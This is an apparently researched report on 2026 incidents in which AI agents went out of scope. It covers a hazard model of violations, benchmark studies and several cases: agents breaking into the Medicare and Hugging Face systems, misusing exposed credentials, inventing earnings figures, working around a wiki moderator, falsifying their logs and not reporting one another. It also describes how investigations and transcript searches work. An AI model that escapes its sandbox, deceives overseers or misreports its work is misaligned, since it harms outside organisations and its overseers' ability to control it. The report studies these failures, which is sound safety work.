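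A *hazard* is the chance that one of these endings occurs at a given attempt, if the run has lasted that long. Bouke writes $s$ for completion, $g$ for safe stopping and $e$ for an out-of-scope effect, and splits the last into two factors:

$$e = a \times b$$

Here $a$ is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope, and $b$ is the chance that the environment lets it through. If an agent tries in 10% of runs and one try in ten succeeds, $e$ is 1%. An agent that tries in 1% of runs in a completely open environment has the same $e$, so a record of blocked tries can distinguish the two agents, but successful intrusions alone can't. Bouke cites an experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley in which one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, or half of the runs in which it tried.

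The chance of an out-of-scope effect within the whole budget builds up attempt by attempt:

$$F_E(K) = e_1 + (1-h_1)\,e_2 + \dots + (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_{K-1})\,e_K$$

Here $e_t$ is the chance of an out-of-scope effect at attempt $t$, and $h_t$ is the total chance that the run ends there. Each bracket is the chance that the run survives one of the earlier attempts. If the hazards stay the same throughout, the sum simplifies to

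$$F_E(K) = \frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right]$$

Suppose an agent has ten attempts, never stops safely, and at each attempt has a 1% chance of completing the task and a 1% chance of an out-of-scope effect. The chance $h$ that the run ends at any given attempt is then 2%, and the chance that it ends within ten attempts is $1-0.98^{10}$, or 18.3%. Half of those endings are out of scope, so the chance of an out-of-scope ending is about 9.1% (Bouke prints 0.092). If both per-attempt chances are 10% instead, it is 44.6%. Completion and out-of-scope effects are equally likely in both examples, but the run usually ends sooner in the second. A violation rate therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the number of attempts allowed.

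Rearranging the formula gives the largest budget that keeps the risk below a chosen level. In the first example, keeping the risk under 5% allows a maximum of five attempts.

With $N$ independent agents, the chance that at least one produces an out-of-scope effect is $1-(1-F_E(K))^N$. If each agent has a 9.1% risk, the combined risk is about 62% for ten agents and about 99% for fifty. Irregular put its incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, there would still be a 39% chance of at least one incident in 5,000 independent simulations.

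But agents that run on the same model in the same environment are unlikely to be independent. If one finds a way out, the others may well find it too. In that case, Bouke's formula gives only a range, from 9.1% to 91% for the ten agents above. The formula also assumes that agents share nothing, whereas OpenAI's agents exchanged working exploits. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the incident, points out that some steps in the attack were not serious on their own. Because the agents shared their work, no single agent had to take them all.

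### What the 22 incidents have in common

Bouke also audited 22 incidents that became public between January 2025 and September 2026. Twelve happened in evaluations and six in internal tests. In three more, agents reached public services from training or evaluation environments. Only one, the deletion of a production database in July 2025, happened during customer use. The list omits the accidents at PocketOS and Amazon, so the audit is mainly evidence about tests.

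According to the reports, the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help in 13 incidents. The reports on five others don't mention stopping. In the remaining four, Gemini itself ended its three intrusions, which Bouke counts as one incident; the Anthropic research model stopped after breaking in; the early Claude Opus 4.6's abort command failed; and a Claude 4 model contacted regulators and the media without permission during a test.

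Bouke found open network access in 19 of the 22 incidents. This seems to favour the security explanation, but the count includes both access that people left open and access that agents gained only by defeating a barrier, as in the Hugging Face case.

Agents produced an effect outside their scope in 20 of the incidents, and in the other two the effect stayed inside a sandbox by design. This doesn't mean that $b$ is usually high, because companies mostly report attempts that succeeded. Bouke acknowledges that the reports don't include how many other attempts the barriers blocked, so neither $a$ nor $b$ can be calculated from them.

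Published tests could in principle provide the missing evidence, but few record what is needed. Of 102 evaluations that Bouke examined, only 23 even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and only 20 fully recorded both safe stopping and violations. None published everything needed to estimate the whole model.

### Impossible tasks

Six of the 22 incidents involved a task that the agent could not complete within its scope, so $s$ is zero in the model. If the agent never stops safely and nobody stops it, the probability of an out-of-scope effect approaches 1 as attempts continue, however small $e$ is. If the agent can stop safely, with probability $g$ at each attempt, the long-run risk is $e/(e+g)$. When $g$ is four times $e$, the risk never exceeds 20%.

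OpenAI lists impossible tasks first among its causes for the Hugging Face incident, alongside the models' persistence and the messages between agents. In its own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the whole set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke uses these figures to compare the two groups of tasks. If agents discussed 100 tasks, 93 were among the 198 that no model had solved, or 47% of that group. The other seven were among the remaining 700, or 1%. The ratio is

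$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

and it would be the same for any number of discussed tasks. Because OpenAI rounded the 93%, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.

This difference is very large, but it describes which tasks agents discussed, not how often they attacked anyone. Some of the 198 tasks may also be very hard rather than impossible. An agent that can't finish a task keeps working until its budget runs out, so part of the difference may come from more attempts rather than a greater tendency to break rules on each attempt. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing participation of about zero at the three lowest of seven effort settings and about 7% at the highest.

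The chance of a violation may also rise as a run goes on. According to *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents usually break a rule only after repeated failures have shown that the task can't be done, and then describe the rule as a guideline. The simplified formula assumes constant hazards, so if this pattern is common, a short trial will underestimate the risk of a long run.

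The count of six is also uncertain. When a second reader coded the 22 incidents independently, the two readers agreed in only 55% of cases on whether the task was possible, mostly because one inferred an answer that the other thought the report didn't support. In one OpenAI test, an agent had instructions to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's documentation asked for a public submission on GitHub. The agent found a flaw in its sandbox and made the public submission. Bouke classes that task as possible, but *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's objective as impossible under the rules in force.

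### Changing one factor at a time

Experiments can show how a different model or a better barrier would have changed the outcome, which incident reports can't. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the automatic tests for ordinary programming tasks so that they contradicted the task description. Some of the altered tests required two different results from the same calculation. The models' instructions were to follow the description and to stop if they found a flawed test, so a program could pass only by cheating.

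On one set of realistic software tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. When the researchers let it end a task by asking for human help, the rate fell to 9%. The same option cut the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The option may have made the models stop more often, or made them less inclined to cheat in the first place. Bouke notes that these effects can't be separated using the published rates, because the researchers did not report stopping separately.

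Zhong and colleagues also varied the models' access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance and prevented edits, though a model could still write a program that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. These models all date from 2025, and they violated a specification rather than breaking into anything, so the percentages are weak evidence about the 2026 incidents. The evidence that a way to quit helps is stronger, because Anthropic's research model also gave up every time Anthropic replayed its run with that option.

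An agent can use such an option only if it recognises that the task is impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes how to make solvable tasks impossible by removing the tools that every successful run had used. According to Bouke, nine models wrongly carried on with 23.5% to 73.9% of these tasks.

Agents can also break rules when they could finish the task without doing so. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested five models on simulated office and computing tasks that could always be completed within the rules. It varied how urgent the task was, whether the agent's condensed record of its work still contained the rules, and whether a forbidden action was available. When one was available, agents took it in 9.33% of runs if they still had the rules and in 55% if the rules were missing.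 Urgency made little difference, raising the violation rate from 14.5% to 17.7% across all runs, including those where no forbidden action was available and violations were impossible.

In ten further kinds of work, where the rules were missing, the task was urgent and a forbidden action was available, the violation rate was 62%. Restoring the rules reduced it to zero, even though the action was still available. The researchers also tested compaction, which condenses an agent's record and may have erased Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. In four kinds of work, agents went out of scope in 87% of runs when the condensed record omitted the rules, and in none when it preserved them. These violations are weak evidence of bad aims, because an agent that has lost a rule can hardly be defying it, although the agents did carry them out. Missing rules can't explain the Hugging Face attack, since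 many of the agents involved noted that the target was off limits.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues' *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents break a rule they have access to when they can't reach their goal otherwise. Across 12 open-weight models in simulated workplaces, agents broke rules written in internal documents in 32.2% of runs. The rate rose to 43.6% when the harness kept telling them to finish, and almost all of the violations under this pressure came after the agent had displayed the rule. When the user stated the same rule directly, the rates were 4.7% without the pressure and 8.5% with it. With the rule in a document and the same pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The environment and the harness were the same for both, so this difference has to come from the models, and it is some of the clearest evidence for the alignment explanation.

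*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence for the security explanation. The researchers rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, each with a matched version that lacked only the hazard given as the cause in the original report. In their version of the Replit accident, the hazard was a set of software tests that used the live database. Current models erased live records in about half of the runs with that hazard, and in none of the 15 runs where the tests used a temporary database.

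Across all replications, agents built on five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. The low rate without the hazard is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the matched versions so that the harm couldn't happen. Even with the hazard, most runs ended without harm, so the agent's choices still mattered.

Many of these accidents don't fit either explanation well. Of 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, Wang and colleagues found that the agent had followed its instructions but missed an ordinary hazard. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the rate of harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left the rate between 83% and 98%. Because the specific warning had such a large effect,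 the agents were probably careless or ignorant of the danger rather than willing to cause harm.

### Why the two factors are not separate causes

The multiplication is exact, but $a$ and $b$ each depend on both the agent and its surroundings. Bouke therefore rejects reading $a$ as the model's share of the blame and $b$ as the platform's.

The environment affects how often an agent attempts a violation, as when Anthropic told its models, incorrectly, that they had no internet access. A compaction program that drops a rule also makes attempts more frequent, without any change to the model. So does a harness that repeatedly prompts the agent to finish. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on impossible office tasks, such a harness doubled the violation rate across four models, from 29.2% to 58.3%.

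The agent also affects how often the environment fails to contain it. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got past the same controls with a better method, exploiting the package server. A more capable model can therefore raise $b$ on an unchanged platform.

The factors are also linked through training, because a gap in a training environment can give the finished model a tendency that it carries to other platforms. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to set a specific update time on a social media post, although the interface had no option for this. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time and received a positive reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that drove the July attack.

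We can still ask what would have changed the outcome in a particular case. A separate database would have protected Jason Lemkin's records at Replit whichever model he used. In AISI's test, the model had internet access by design, and when Anthropic replayed the GitHub attack, three other models seldom or never began it, so the choice of model mattered a great deal. At Hugging Face, either a different model or a stronger barrier could have prevented the attack, so there is no useful answer to which was the sole cause.

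### Which remedy changes what

Most remedies act mainly on one quantity in Bouke's model, though they can have side effects on the others.

| Remedy | Mainly changes | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and clearer instructions | How often the agent tries ($a$) and how often it stops ($g$) | Developer; operator, for instructions |
| Isolation, narrow permissions, fewer exposed credentials, unique target names | How often a try succeeds ($b$) | Host and operator |
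| Checking that tasks have a permitted solution | The chance of proper completion ($s$) | Operator or testing firm |
| A working way to quit | Safe stopping ($g$) | Whoever builds the harness |
| A limit on attempts | The retry budget ($K$) | Operator |
| A monitor that ends the run | Adds another possible ending | Whoever runs the monitor |

A monitor that only records events changes none of these unless somebody acts on the records. A model's willingness to stop is also not enough if the harness fails to carry out the command, as happened with the early Claude Opus 4.6.

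Halving either $a$ or $b$ reduces $e$ by the same amount. Whether this helps more than giving the agent a way to quit depends on how long the agent runs. The next table applies Bouke's formula to an impossible task with a 1% chance of an out-of-scope effect on each attempt. The inputs are invented for illustration.

| Change | Risk after 10 attempts | Risk after 100 attempts | Risk with no limit |
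|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| Halve $a$ or $b$ | 4.9% | 39% | 100% |
| Agent stops safely at 4% of attempts | 8.0% | 20% | 20% |

A better barrier or a better-behaved model helps more than safe stopping in a short run, but safe stopping helps more in a long run because the agent will eventually get past a barrier that only slows it down. OpenAI gave some of its July agents enough budget to work for days, and OpenAI says they rarely gave up on a task.

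## What damage the incidents did

Bouke's formula counts every out-of-scope effect the same, whether an agent reads a few file names or deletes a live database, so it doesn't measure how much harm an incident did. In many of the 2026 cases the known harm is small, and much of what is reported about the rest relies on the word of the company whose agent was responsible.

### Harm, near misses and demonstrated weaknesses

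An incident causes *realised harm* when a real party suffers a consequence, such as losing data or spending a week on repairs. In a *near miss*, an agent could have caused harm but didn't. A *demonstrated weakness* is a flaw that someone, usually a researcher, exposes on purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that did or could have caused harm to individuals, property or the environment. A count based on that definition can include many incidents that caused no harm.

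OpenAI disclosed a near miss on 18 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient after its context (the text it was working from) was reset. It never ran the scripts and sent no email. OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training its models to resist prompt injection, but says it is uncertain. If the agent had copied even one private message, the incident would have caused actual harm.

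Other near misses are stopped by a defence that works. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on a US Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

A weakness becomes a harm when it affects an outsider. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Their paper called this a "real-world exploit", but *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer. Another research demonstration ran an attacker's code on the computers of 16 people who had not consented, and the registry counts that as realised harm. By the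 same rule, the outside companies that Claude and Gemini broke into during tests suffered realised harm.

The damage an incident does sometimes depends on what a person does next. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that used exposed API keys without authorisation while looking for earnings figures. When it still couldn't find the figures, it invented them and presented them as data from the requested source. This was a near miss if the user noticed that the figures were invented, but a user who invested based on them could have lost money.

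### What the Agent Incident Registry counts

Kumar and his co-authors at Anaconda, a software company, compiled a registry of 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, and merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates. Each record needed a source they could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that established the event. They set aside 52 leads that lacked this support.

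One person made or settled the initial labels, and a second, who could see those labels, checked all 487 records. The check could catch errors but couldn't measure how often two independent readers would agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how they collect and code the incidents.

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself acted. In the others, for example, the AI was an attacker's target, a person acted on its output, or the system was a different kind of machine. Of the 336, 81 involved realised harm, or 24%. The share varies enormously with how the event became public:

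| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Weakness reported through responsible disclosure | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Nobody knows how many times agents were run, so the registry can't calculate a failure rate per run. Instead, it reports the share of disclosures that involved harm, which is 24%. That figure depends heavily on how many weaknesses researchers chose to publish. If they had published twice as many, with the same proportion of them causing harm, the overall share would have fallen below 15% with no change in how agents behaved. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40%.

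Across all 487 records, 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker (95%) caused actual harm. This larger group includes physical machines as well as generative systems. Failures that a barrier stopped mostly go unreported, here as in Bouke's audit, so 95% is not a reliable estimate of how often such failures do damage.

Of the registry's 336 records, 54% of those on fully autonomous systems involve realised harm, compared with 8% of those on simple assistants. This gap is mostly a result of what researchers publish, because most of the records on assistants are weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated. Among attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, autonomous systems caused realised harm in 30 of 33 records and assistants in 6 of 7, though seven records are too few to show that independence makes no difference.

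Daily counts have the same limitation. According to Hindustan Times, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The increase could be due to more incidents, more agents or more attention after the Hugging Face attack.

### The Medicare statistics portal

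In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

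The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public interface without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says the information the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records.

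That assurance relies largely on OpenAI's own review. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had not noticed the break-in. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the break-in might never have been discovered without the company's email. The agency did search its own logs for anything beyond what OpenAI had described. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network.

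The government's early statements were less reliable on the details. A briefing for ministers on 18 September said there was no evidence that anyone had accessed or altered data, although OpenAI's email had already described an agent reading files and creating one. Albanese initially named three other Australian websites that the agents might have interacted with. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, including the Medicare portal, and that some of it was not public.

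Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and on the known facts he was right. For comparison, a 2022 breach at the health insurer Medibank compromised personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million current and former customers, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Services Australia could delete a test file and repair the code, but it could not undo the agent's exposure of information to OpenAI's systems.

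The flaw was more dangerous than the agent's use of it. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. Until then, a criminal who found the same flaw could have tried to go further than the agent did.

### Wikis as message boards

In the largest known alteration of an outsider's website, OpenAI's agents edited DSEWiki, a German wiki for software developers, without breaking in. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE. On 24 May 2026 the agents began posting lists of links there for one another. A moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, by Willison's count.

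On 19 June the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ" that the moderator would reach last. Activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, and resumed briefly on 1 July. Nolan (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits in total, while SiliconANGLE cites a research group, the Nightingale Collective, that found about 17,000 posts.

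Other sites had far less to clean up. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) cites six independent investigations that found agents using more than ten further websites. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes wiki-style sites, personal websites of Polish technology workers and a university's link shortener. Between May and July, agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters judged that this activity was not hacking and in some respects closer to spam.

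One of these cases also exposed a user's access key. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. Those requests put the agents' queries about FBI crime data, along with the key, into a log that anyone could see. The key's owner could cancel it, but someone had to notice the exposure first.

The agents' aims are more disputed than what they posted. In a letter on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI's agents of a "campaign to evade its safeguards and monitoring" that included hijacking public websites. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer who investigated the activity, gave Reuters a simpler explanation, that agents told only to read have to find clever ways of leaving information behind. Independent researchers found more than 100 messages on text-sharing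 sites in which agents coordinated on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa, which fits his account. But the ZZZ pages show agents working around a person who was plainly trying to remove their posts.

A wiki's owner can usually restore its pages by deleting the additions, so the lasting loss was mostly the moderators' time. OpenAI treated the wiki activity as another example of misalignment it had already documented, not as a security incident like the Hugging Face attack, which had compromised the security of both companies. That distinction makes sense for a security team, but it gives little weight to the time a volunteer must spend deleting thousands of pages.

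### More than 100 notifications

On 25 September OpenAI said it was notifying outside organisations if its models might have bypassed their security controls, impaired their services or otherwise affected their websites. It had contacted dozens by then, and later said it had notified more than 100 by 26 September, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

This is a count of notifications, and the number of victims could be lower or higher. Information Age describes them as notices of cybersecurity incidents, but OpenAI says a notification doesn't necessarily mean an incident occurred and may only point out a weakness the recipient might want to fix. OpenAI also expected to notify more organisations as its review continued, and its agents may have affected some that it never identifies.

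Some of the activity in the American government cases that OpenAI disclosed the same day was limited. On two Securities and Exchange Commission websites, the agents accessed information that was already public, and OpenAI found no change to the agency's data or systems. At the Census Bureau, they obtained public data with developer credentials they had found online, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*. This exposed no secrets, but the agents used someone else's credentials without authorisation. Transluce also reported activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

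OpenAI has not published figures on how many recipients had data exposed, pages altered or services slowed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face attack was "still the most severe event we've seen". By his account, OpenAI had found nothing worse by late September, but this doesn't show how severe a typical incident was.

### Interruptions, repairs and trust

Interruptions, such as those at Amazon and PocketOS, are easier to measure because they have a beginning and an end. In Australia, the agent had left the Medicare portal running, and the interruption came when Services Australia took the portal offline as a precaution.

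Responding to an incident can take more work than the original damage would suggest. At Services Australia, which rated its incident "low" in impact, analysts worked overnight to investigate OpenAI's report, penetration testers helped confirm the flaw, and a technical team began fixing the code. Lawyers, several ministers' offices and the country's signals intelligence agency were also involved. The government then set up a taskforce and asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer system.

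OpenAI's investigation into what its agents did is one of the few expenses with a published figure. The company said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of records with around 7,000 dedicated graphics processors, according to Information Age. That doesn't include what outsiders spent. If 100 notified organisations each had one employee check their systems for a week, the total would be about two years of one person's work.

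The damage to trust is even harder to measure. Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to Altman and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay in notifying his government. Blumenthal's letter also cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures, but does not prove them. Kwon conceded that the company's response "was not good enough". These statements are evidence of damaged relations with two governments, but they don't show whether customers have stopped using OpenAI's products. According to Hindustan Times, several US banks are reportedly restricting what their own agents can access, which could reflect lost trust or ordinary caution about a new technology.

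No one has published the financial cost of Hugging Face's repairs, the public servants' hours in Canberra or the private code that left Hugging Face's servers. Replit offered Jason Lemkin a refund, but the moderator of DSEWiki had no contract with OpenAI under which to ask for one.

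## How incidents are investigated

Services Australia learned of the break-in at its Medicare statistics portal only because OpenAI told it. Much of what is public about the other 2026 incidents also comes from companies that examined their own records and chose to publish the results. An investigator has to establish what happened, which model and version acted, on whose instructions, with what permissions, and why. Investigators can establish most of this from records, if somebody has kept them, but they usually have to infer why an agent acted as it did.

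### The evidence and its holders

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Action log: each command and its result | What the agent did, and in what order | Whoever runs the harness |
| Reasoning the model wrote before acting | How it described its task and situation at the time | Whoever serves the model; customers may get only a summary |
| Prompts, settings and credentials | Whose instructions it had, and what it was able to do | Operator and application company |
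| Network and server records | What reached other systems, and when | Host and victim, each for its own machines |
| Version and training records | Which model acted, and where its habits came from | Developer |

Records can also expire before anyone discovers an incident. AWS keeps traffic to Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days, but Anthropic didn't discover its January break-in until August. Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests. If a customer's agent had caused the same incident through AWS, AWS's copy of the traffic might have been gone for six months by then.

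A second record of an event is useful because an agent may be able to alter the first. Some of OpenAI's agents made their logs show commands they had not run. A network record on a machine the agent can't reach would help an investigator detect such false entries.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

When Jason Lemkin asked Replit's agent why it had deleted his database, it replied that it had "panicked". Such an answer is weak evidence of the cause, because a model produces text that fits the conversation so far, which in this case included a destructive command, a missing database and an angry customer. The model has at best limited access to the calculations that led to the command. A different model given the same transcript could write an equally convincing apology for a deletion it had not carried out.

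Lemkin could check the agent's claims about the damage, which it had exaggerated, and about recovery, which it had wrongly called impossible. Nobody could check its account of its motive, and there is no reason to trust that account more than the other claims. It was useful at most as a lead to compare with the command log.

What a model writes before it acts is better evidence than what it writes afterwards, because it has not yet been asked to explain itself, but it can still mislead. Before Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". According to Anthropic, it then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026 and partly because it didn't recognise the (genuine) authorities that certified its connections.

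The model's written belief that it was in a simulation was probably not the main cause of the attack. When Anthropic replayed the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model doubted that it was in a simulation far more often, but went out of scope about as often as before. Without the replay, an investigator would have concluded that the false belief caused the attack. Such replays are the best available test of a stated motive, but they require access to the model.

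### The victim's reconstruction

Hugging Face began its investigation with traces on its own servers and did not know whose agents had left them. Its most useful evidence came from the hijacked container on Modal. According to the company's summary, quoted by Schneier, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from that container while it was fighting the intrusion. It matched these logs with its own platform records and sorted the agents' actions into about 6,280 clusters.

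The agents had encrypted many of their instructions and split them into pieces. Hugging Face deciphered most of them with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model it used after commercial models refused the work. Hugging Face says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran on the company's own computers, the analysis didn't send any stolen credentials outside the company.

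This inquiry was strongest on how the attacker got in and what damage was done. It found two flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. One let the attacker read a server's files, including passwords, and the other let the attacker run commands on the server. A victim is well placed to find such flaws because it has the machines and the code.

Hugging Face's investigation established less about who had attacked and why. The company needed OpenAI to identify the models. Its summary describes the attacker as "the agent" and concludes that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Investigators who could read the agents' messages later counted about 700 participants and found that most were looking for information about the scorer. Hugging Face's inference was reasonable, since the only customer datasets the agents opened appeared to concern the test, but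 that choice of files is also consistent with a search for information about the scorer.

### OpenAI's report on its own agents

For a time, Hugging Face, the injured company, was a better public source on the incident than OpenAI. Forlini (2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures in a 29 July headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI gave more detail in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published its full report three weeks later.

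OpenAI had by far the widest access. It could examine its network, its training runs and the agents' transcripts, and question the staff who had responded to the alerts. Only OpenAI could have traced the message board to a failed spreadsheet task in May, or shown that the agents had kept attacking OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face shut them out. OpenAI also brought in outside advisers to check its main findings. One was the security firm CrowdStrike, which was assisting the company's lawyers.

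The report concentrates on technical lessons. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing. As a result, the report doesn't explain what on-call staff knew about the risk when they saw no need to stop the run on 27 June, or who had the authority to overrule them. It also withholds the name of one outside service where the agents misused a user's account.

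*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objects that the report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or OpenAI's employees. The objection is fair because readers can't check a claim about what the agents were trying to do without seeing what the agents wrote, although they can check a technical claim about Artifactory against JFrog's security notices.

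### Six days on OpenAI's premises

The outside review by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt supplies some of that reasoning. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the question about the test. The investigators had planned to spend two days on the premises, but they made three visits totalling six days and spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

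The investigators depended on OpenAI for every record. The company first gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit.

On the second visit, the investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three to an agent. A larger check by OpenAI indicated that the transcripts the investigators had been using covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

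For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for ExploitGym runs that mentioned the message board. The investigators estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They learned only from these additional records that agents had falsified some of their logs, and that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent. They would have missed both if the review had ended after the planned two days.

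Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One summarised how an attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent, asked to check, suggested that the summary exaggerated the problem, since other agents had approved the submission. The investigators caught no deliberate lies but weren't confident they would have noticed one.

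Agents may not report each other. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents had considered alerting a person, but none had tried.

The August review was narrow. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, so they could not replay its decisions with one detail changed. They also did not examine how training had produced its behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in July METR had asked for a broader investigation to establish whether agents would do worse things under other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts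 sooner.

### Searching transcripts for unknown incidents

The three inquiries into the Hugging Face attack all started from an event that someone had noticed, but Anthropic began its investigation without one. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it started searching past hacking tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It covered 141,006 runs, using an AI agent for much of the work, and identified three incidents by the next day. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion on its own.

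The main advantage of a transcript search is that it can find incidents nobody knows about, which neither a victim nor an outside reviewer can investigate. But a search covers only the records that someone thought to include. Anthropic's search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic identified them in August while preparing material for METR's outside review, and then found the January case among them.

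Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. The search had two stages and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute without a break would need more than 17 years to finish. A developer has to rely on models to read transcripts at this scale, and few other developers could carry out such a search.

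A developer that searches its records for incidents and finds none should say which records it searched and how it tested the search. One test would be to add transcripts of known incidents to the records and count how many the search finds. Anthropic's first search would have looked reliable on this test if the added transcripts had come only from runs it covered, because its fault was that it left out other runs.

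Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents as it learned more. In July, a week after starting its investigation, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, after the replays, it had also identified two alignment problems. Early reports are useful for warning others, but their accounts of causes are often provisional.

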